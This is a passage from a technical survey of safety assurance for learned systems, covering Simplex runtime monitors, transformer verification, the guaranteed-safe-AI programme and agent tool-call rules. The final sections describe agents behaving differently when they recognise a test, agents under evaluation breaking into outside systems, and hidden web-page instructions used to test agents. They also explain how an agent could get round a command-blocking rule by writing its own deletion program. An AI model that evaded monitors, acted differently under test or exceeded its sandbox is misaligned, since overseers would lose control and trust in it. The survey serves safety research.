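All these statistical guarantees assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated a case where this assumption fails. In 20 runs, an aircraft taxied along a runway using a network trained on clear mornings, and it started to rain after 20 seconds. The network's estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in every run. More calibration runs in clear weather would not have revealed this failure.

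Some newer methods tolerate a limited difference between the calibration runs and later use. One method, published by Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues in 2024, does this by widening the conformal limits. But someone has to set the maximum difference in advance, and rain may well cause a larger one.

Another option is to detect the problem while the system is running. Sinha and colleagues use an anomaly score, a number that rises when an image looks unlike the training data. Conformal prediction sets the threshold at which the aircraft stops relying on the network. This requires some trial runs in the new conditions, including failures, but far fewer samples than retraining the network.

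### Handing control to a backup

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a condition while the system operates. In *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and colleagues (2023) use formal specifications to generate the monitors that check VIVAS simulations. On the road, a monitor could check both the requirement and the assumptions behind a proof, such as a maximum pedestrian speed, to detect when the proof no longer applies.

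A runtime monitor can't prevent a violation if it reacts only after the violation occurs. If it raises an alarm when the gap ahead of a fast car falls to 5 metres, the car can't stop in time. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, avoids this by pairing a complex controller with a simple, verified backup. The monitor hands control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

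For the brake, the backup applies full braking at 8 m/s². It can keep a car with speed v at least 5 metres from a stationary man if

gap − v²/16 ≥ 5.

The monitor has to switch slightly earlier than this, because the car keeps moving until the next check. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car can accelerate by at most 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car travels another 0.1v + 0.015 metres and gains 0.3 metres per second. The network can therefore stay in control only if

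gap − (0.1v + 0.015) − (v + 0.3)²/16 ≥ 5.

At 20 metres per second, the gap has to be at least 32.8 metres.

If this condition holds, the backup can still stop the car at the next check, whatever the network does until then. If it doesn't, the backup brakes at once, and the previous check guarantees there is enough room. The car therefore never comes too close, provided it starts in a safe state and the assumptions about the brakes, the measurements and the man are right. The proof works for any network, even one an attacker has taken over, because it doesn't use any property of the network.

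It is hard to prove that the backup works from enough states. Its certified region of attraction is the set of states from which it provably recovers, and the complex controller can operate only inside that region. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that underestimating the region makes the system more cautious than necessary. If the proof for the brake assumes a deceleration of only 6 m/s² in case the road is wet, the switching distance rises to 41.4 metres, and on a dry road the car brakes almost 9 metres too early. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing between several backup controllers and constructing the region during operation for the current conditions.

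Handing control back can also be slow. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a learned controller and a verified backup keep a mobile robot within 0.9 metres of its path. The backup never had to take over on one path, but it did on a square path, where the robot stayed in backup mode for 12.45 seconds until it could switch back safely.

### Nine needless stops out of ten

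*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a simulated car's backup intervenes unnecessarily. A modern driving network steered the car, and a separate program checked lidar data for obstacles. If the network missed an obstacle that the program classified as dangerous, the backup stopped the car.

The lidar program, from *Perception Simplex* (2022), uses geometry instead of a neural network. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

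To create a fault, Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present. They put the obstacle either in the car's lane or harmlessly beside it, and ran each combination ten times:

| System | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
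| Network with lidar backup | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Network with lidar backup and lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The backup prevented every collision, but it stopped the car in 9 of the 10 runs in which there was nothing to avoid. When the lidar program also received the positions of the lane markings from the network, needless stops fell to 3 in 10. In most cases the car then only released the throttle as it passed. These rates come from scenes chosen to provoke unnecessary braking, so they don't show how often the car would stop in ordinary traffic.

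Bansal and colleagues also tried giving the driving software the obstacle's position so it could plan a new path before the backup intervened. They tested this with a different simulator and planner, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs with the obstacle in the lane.

The safety guarantee is deterministic, but it holds only if the sensors work, the car stays below the calculated speed, and obstacles are stationary or moving away. It therefore does not cover a child running into the road. *Perception Simplex* also gives a rule of thumb that the lidar's range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, which would reduce a 75-metre range to 75 centimetres.

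### A monitor with the same fault

A monitor is of little use if it fails together with the network it guards. Suppose a program removes noise from the lidar data before the network and the monitor receive it. If the program also removes a person from the data, neither can detect that person. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee no longer holds if the monitor receives data from an earlier stage that the guarded network also depends on.

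They allow the lane data because lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's results. But the driving network computes both from the same camera and lidar data, so fog could cause errors in both at once. The lidar program might then place the man in the wrong lane and ignore him.

Bansal and colleagues give a formula for the risk of an accident when the system makes a lane error and also misses an obstacle. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle causes one when there is no backup, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the backup. The risk is f₁ with the original backup and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with a backup that also uses the lane data. The increase, which they call marginal, depends on all three probabilities. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 (made-up values), the risk rises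 from 10% to about 50%. They note that neither design guarantees safety when both errors occur.

The backup also has to work without the failed component. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its camera becomes unreliable. Landing immediately could put it in a tree or on a road, so the controller constantly adjusts the flight path to keep a safe landing place within reach. Once the drone has landed in a field, it no longer needs the camera to avoid a collision.

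A runtime monitor also needs to detect which perception errors endanger the whole system, since a large prediction error doesn't always make it fail. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) looks for images that would lead an aircraft steered by TaxiNet off the runway. A backup controller then slows the aircraft until the images improve. Such checks take time, and in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a similar safety mechanism reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 times a second.

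### The argument against provable guarantees

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods can't provide provable safety guarantees for systems with learned components. They reason that engineers write conventional software to a specification, so they can reasonably hope that a carefully checked program has no faults. But a neural network learns from examples, and its failures are too easy to find for anyone to expect perfection.

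Exact verification doesn't scale to large networks, and testing can't guarantee the absence of failures. Developers also can't anticipate everything a car will encounter on a city street.

Bensalem and colleagues propose analysing the whole system in simulation and the network separately, and improving the network until further testing stops helping. The network then operates alongside a monitor that compares each new input with earlier ones. To build the monitor, engineers record the network's internal values for many labelled inputs, group similar ones and enclose each group in a box. The monitor accepts the network's answer if the new input falls in a positive box, where the network handled the earlier inputs correctly, and rejects it if the input falls in a negative box, where it didn't.

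The intended guarantee has the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where the error is the probability that the network is wrong on an input met in operation. Reaching it takes two estimates: how often the network is wrong within each box, and how often new inputs fall inside the boxes at all. For example, if the network is right on 1,000 independent inputs from one box, the zero-failure bound puts its error rate there below 0.3% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 such boxes, about 50 of these limits could be wrong. Making all of them hold together with 95% confidence raises each limit to about 1%.

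Bensalem and colleagues leave the method for combining the two estimates to future work and acknowledge that the result would be weaker than a deterministic guarantee. The engineers would also need fresh inputs to estimate the error in each box. If they drew a box around inputs that the network got right, those inputs couldn't show how often it is wrong there.

Their criticism of existing work is too broad if it includes runtime assurance. A Simplex proof gives a provable guarantee that holds however badly the network behaves. But they are right that such a proof depends on assumptions about the road that no verifier can check, such as the absence of fog or running children. Their own guarantee also depends on an assumption that the labelled inputs come from the same distribution as those the car will meet later.

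## Language models and the agents built on them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a page-long answer takes hundreds of runs. In an agent, the model can also write commands, known as tool calls, in an agreed format, for example to search the web or delete a file. Another program executes each command and adds the result to the model's input.

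Methods that only need to run the system carry over to language models fairly easily. Engineers can test the models, sample their behaviour at random, search for failures and monitor them in use. Proofs about the network itself are much harder to extend to language models.

### What safeNLP verifies

Kaulen and colleagues describe safeNLP, the text-classification benchmark in VNN-COMP. Its two tasks are to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and to recognise medical questions. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, its embedding, and a second network sorts the embeddings into two classes. The verifier analyses only this second network, which has 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 30,000 times as many parameters.

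Each query in the benchmark is built from variants of one sentence that have typing errors, changed words or different phrasing. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the variants. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for fewer than half of the boxes and found counterexamples in the rest.

A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers that may not be the embedding of any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They point out that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to real sentences. Smaller regions are easier to verify, but contain fewer of the sentences users will write.

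The box can also contain sentences that belong in the other class. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If both embeddings lie in a verified box, the classifier is proven to give both sentences the same label, which is wrong for the second.

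A verified classifier can still be useful for screening messages before they reach a larger model, but the proof covers neither Sentence-BERT nor the chatbot's replies.

### Bounds through attention

A proof about the language model itself must specify exactly which input texts it covers. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable versions, the sentence has about 95 trillion variants, too many to test one by one. Researchers therefore usually replace each word's embedding with a continuous region around it and pass these regions through the network.

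The main difficulty is attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by every token's key to get a set of scores, then converts these into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for that token is the average of all the values, using these weights.

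In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies uncertain inputs by known weights. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so it has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two linear upper limits are

qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first limit gives 3 and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, these results are reversed. Using the smaller limit at each point would be tighter, but the minimum of the two linear formulas has a bend in it.

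Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write this minimum with a ReLU. If A and B are the two limits, then

min(A, B) = A − max(0, A − B).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(A − B) gives the limit (1 − α)A + αB, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier can adjust α for each product, as α,β-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

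Liu and colleagues tested their new bounds on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. Each query let the embedding of a single word vary. For networks with one layer, the new bounds were about as good as an earlier method's. For networks with six layers, they sometimes made it possible to verify a region up to 3.6 times as large. The proofs don't cover text generation, because these models only output a label.

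*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately. Ataei proves that exact verification of a head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, because queries are multiplied by keys. If the query is fixed, or if each token can only be replaced by one from a given list, an algorithm can find the exact worst case quickly.

The method bounds the whole head at once, because bounding each operation separately can give very loose bounds. GPT-2 small represents each token by 768 numbers and computes their variance to rescale them. If a change to these numbers has a fixed total size, an attacker could concentrate it on one number or spread it over many, but a verifier that treats the numbers separately allows all of them to change by nearly the full amount simultaneously. In Ataei's example, this overestimates the change's effect on the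 variance by a factor of 767.

On five short prompts, Ataei's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from linear bound propagation. When each token's numbers could change by 0.1% of their overall size, the bound overshot the worst case found by about 1% of the range over which the output could move. When they could change by 2%, the overshoot rose to 21%. Replacing a word with a synonym would probably change the numbers by much more than 2%. A proof about GPT-2's next word would also have to carry the bounds through all 12 layers, but these results cover each attention head separately.

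### Proofs that use a model's internal structure

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Knowing the algorithm might reduce the computation needed to verify the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

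The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. If the input is four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes 64⁴ (about 17 million) runs. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works, for example that attention gives larger numbers more weight. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and computes a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy. This limit holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be too low to be useful.

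Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the error from the parts of each calculation that the explanation left out. These errors had no obvious pattern, so the researchers had to assume the worst case for each, and those worst cases added up.

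Researchers who study larger models often train a stand-in for part of the network, in which only a few neurons are active at a time and each has a readable label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to limit how far the stand-in's output can differ from the original's. In their example of why this matters, the labels for a request about growing a pathogen referred to pathogens, but after a slight rewording they referred to workplace culture, so someone relying on the labels would have let the reworded request through.

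For one layer of GPT-2, a new training method cut the proven limit on the difference by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active labelled neurons that they would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. This is partly because GPT-2 itself isn't always robust, and a verifier can't prove robustness where the model lacks it. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences.

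Ladner and Althoff also had to construct the region of possible values separately at each layer, because verifiers can't yet carry it through the full model. Their results therefore don't combine into a proof about the whole of GPT-2.

### Bounding the responses to one prompt

Robustness of a single prediction guarantees little about a whole answer, because each token changes the input for the next. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) keep the prompt fixed and examine the possible responses. They assume that the system picks each token at random with the probabilities the model computes. The specification is a program that reads a complete response and accepts or rejects it, for example by checking whether it contains an email address.

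BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. It starts from the empty response and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Each extension uses one run of the model to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. At any time, the probabilities of the accepted, rejected and unfinished responses add up to 1. If these are 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38, the chance of an acceptable response is between 0.60 and 0.98.

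Suppose the developers call a prompt risky if this chance is below 99%. The prompt in the example is then certainly risky, although 38% of the probability is still unresolved. To prove a prompt safe, BEAVER would have to find accepted responses with a total probability of at least 99%. That is hard when responses are long, because even if every token in a 100-token response has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000.

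Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. With the same computing budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on random sampling. It can handle far larger models than those in the attention proofs because it runs the network on exact inputs and doesn't have to bound the network's output over a region of inputs. But each result covers only one prompt, so changing a word requires a new analysis.

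To assess many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew them at random from a set of adversarial contexts and applied BEAVER to each. On every task and model, at least 42% of the contexts were risky, with 95% confidence. The result is semi-formal because it combines a sound calculation for each prompt with a statistical estimate across prompts.

Other researchers simplify the problem. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks temporal-logic properties over a limited number of generation steps. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer with a finite-state machine, but its formal guarantees apply only to a restricted type of transformer. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) estimates robustness from samples, without absolute guarantees, on the grounds that formal verification takes too much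 computation for models of this size.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a complete proof about a model's text wouldn't show what happens when someone acts on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving properties of an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
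- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

This is close to the formula S ∥ E ⊨ Φ from the first section, and Seshia is one of the co-authors. The verifier can sometimes check what an AI system produces instead of analysing its neural network. For example, if an AI system proposes a daily schedule for the power stations on an electricity grid, a verifier can check that the schedule keeps every power line below its limit for all levels of demand within the forecast range. The grid operator can then use only schedules that pass. The proof is about the schedule, so it holds however the system produced it.

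Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the most serious risks. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols and not the world, that the relevant parts of the world are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure their current state in enough detail. For example, a proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless would need a model that predicts the sequence's effects on the human body.

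Specifications are also a problem, because nobody has a formula for "harm" and a narrower rule may leave out something important. A capable AI system could make this worse, because a search for plans that pass the verifier may favour plans that exploit mistakes in the world model, just as falsifiers tend to find bugs in a simulator.

Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for enough possibilities, and that a specification can rule out one kind of disaster without defining harm in general. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a backup when they differ. AI systems could also help write the models and specifications, which people would then review.

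These replies are fairly convincing for an electricity grid, where engineers know the physics and the system has few ways to act. They are much weaker for an assistant that writes emails, because its effects depend on what the readers do. If the world model allowed every possible reaction, almost nothing could be proved about the assistant.

The best-known funded programme is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched in 2024 with £59 million in funding and Dalrymple as director. It set out to develop "gatekeepers", systems that use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do, and to test them in specific industries. Limiting the tests to specific industries avoids the hardest part of the objection, which concerns AI systems that can act almost anywhere.

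### Rules for tool calls

Engineers can write formal rules for an agent's tool calls and have an ordinary program check every call before it takes effect. The program is a runtime monitor, with the same advantage as the verified backup in the Simplex architecture. If the agent can act only through the checked calls, and the checker works, the agent can't break the rules, whatever the model outputs.

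AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. For example, a rule could apply whenever the agent tries to run a command, check whether the command deletes files outside the project folder, and block it if it does.

In the developers' tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. Each check took only milliseconds. The developers also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for the robots. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only about 71% of the hazardous actions. People who use a model to write the rules therefore still have to look for hazardous actions the rules miss.

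The imperfect result for code is unsurprising, because a rule describes the form of a command, while the harm comes from what the command does. A rule that blocks the standard delete command doesn't stop an agent from writing a short program that deletes the same files. Engineers can avoid this problem by enforcing the limit at a lower level, for example by denying the agent permission to change files outside the folder.

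Some rules have to take earlier calls into account. To prevent leaks, engineers could require that

always (if the agent reads a customer file, then from that point on it never sends a message outside the company).

A program can enforce this rule exactly, but it also stops the agent from ordering lunch after it has looked up a customer's address. A more permissive rule would require checking whether a message contains customer data, even if the agent has translated or summarised it. The checker would probably need another language model, and the guarantee would then depend on that model's accuracy.

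### Proofs about code that a model writes

Programs are much easier to verify formally than the language models that write them. In languages such as Dafny and Lean, a programmer can write a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A language model can produce the program and the proof, and a conventional checker accepts or rejects them. As with proof certificates for networks, users then have to trust the checker but not the model. The model may need many attempts to find a proof that passes, but failed attempts waste only computing time.

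The specification still needs human attention. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A complete specification is easy to write for sorting, but few people could write one for a web shop.

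Proof languages usually let programmers assume a step and prove it later, so the checker has to reject any generated proof that still contains assumed steps. The proof also relies on a model of the computer and of any other software the program uses, so it may not cover problems such as a full disk or a faulty database.

### Agent evaluations as closed-loop tests

A list of exam questions is an open-loop test of a language model, but an agent works in a closed loop, where its actions affect its later steps. If it deletes the wrong file, for example, that file is missing in every later step. Developers therefore test agents in simulated environments with files, websites and sometimes a second language model that plays the user. A program can then check the final state, such as whether the agent booked the right flight and left the other bookings unchanged.

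The zero-failure bound also applies to agents if the tasks are independent. Agents often behave differently each time they attempt the same task, so developers tend to run each task several times. But running 30 tasks ten times each does not produce 300 independent tasks, and the repetitions provide no information about kinds of task the developers left out.

Testers can also search for failures, for example by hiding instructions in a web page and rewording them until the agent obeys. They rarely have a measure as convenient as the distance to a pedestrian to guide this search. If they can see the model's probabilities, they can use the probability of a forbidden tool call instead. A page that raises it from 0.001% to 5% is a promising starting point even if the agent didn't make the call.

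Simulated offices, like simulated roads, can differ from real ones, and testing agents in them raises two further problems. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so good results may not carry over to real use. The test environment may also not be isolated from outside systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into other organisations' real systems.
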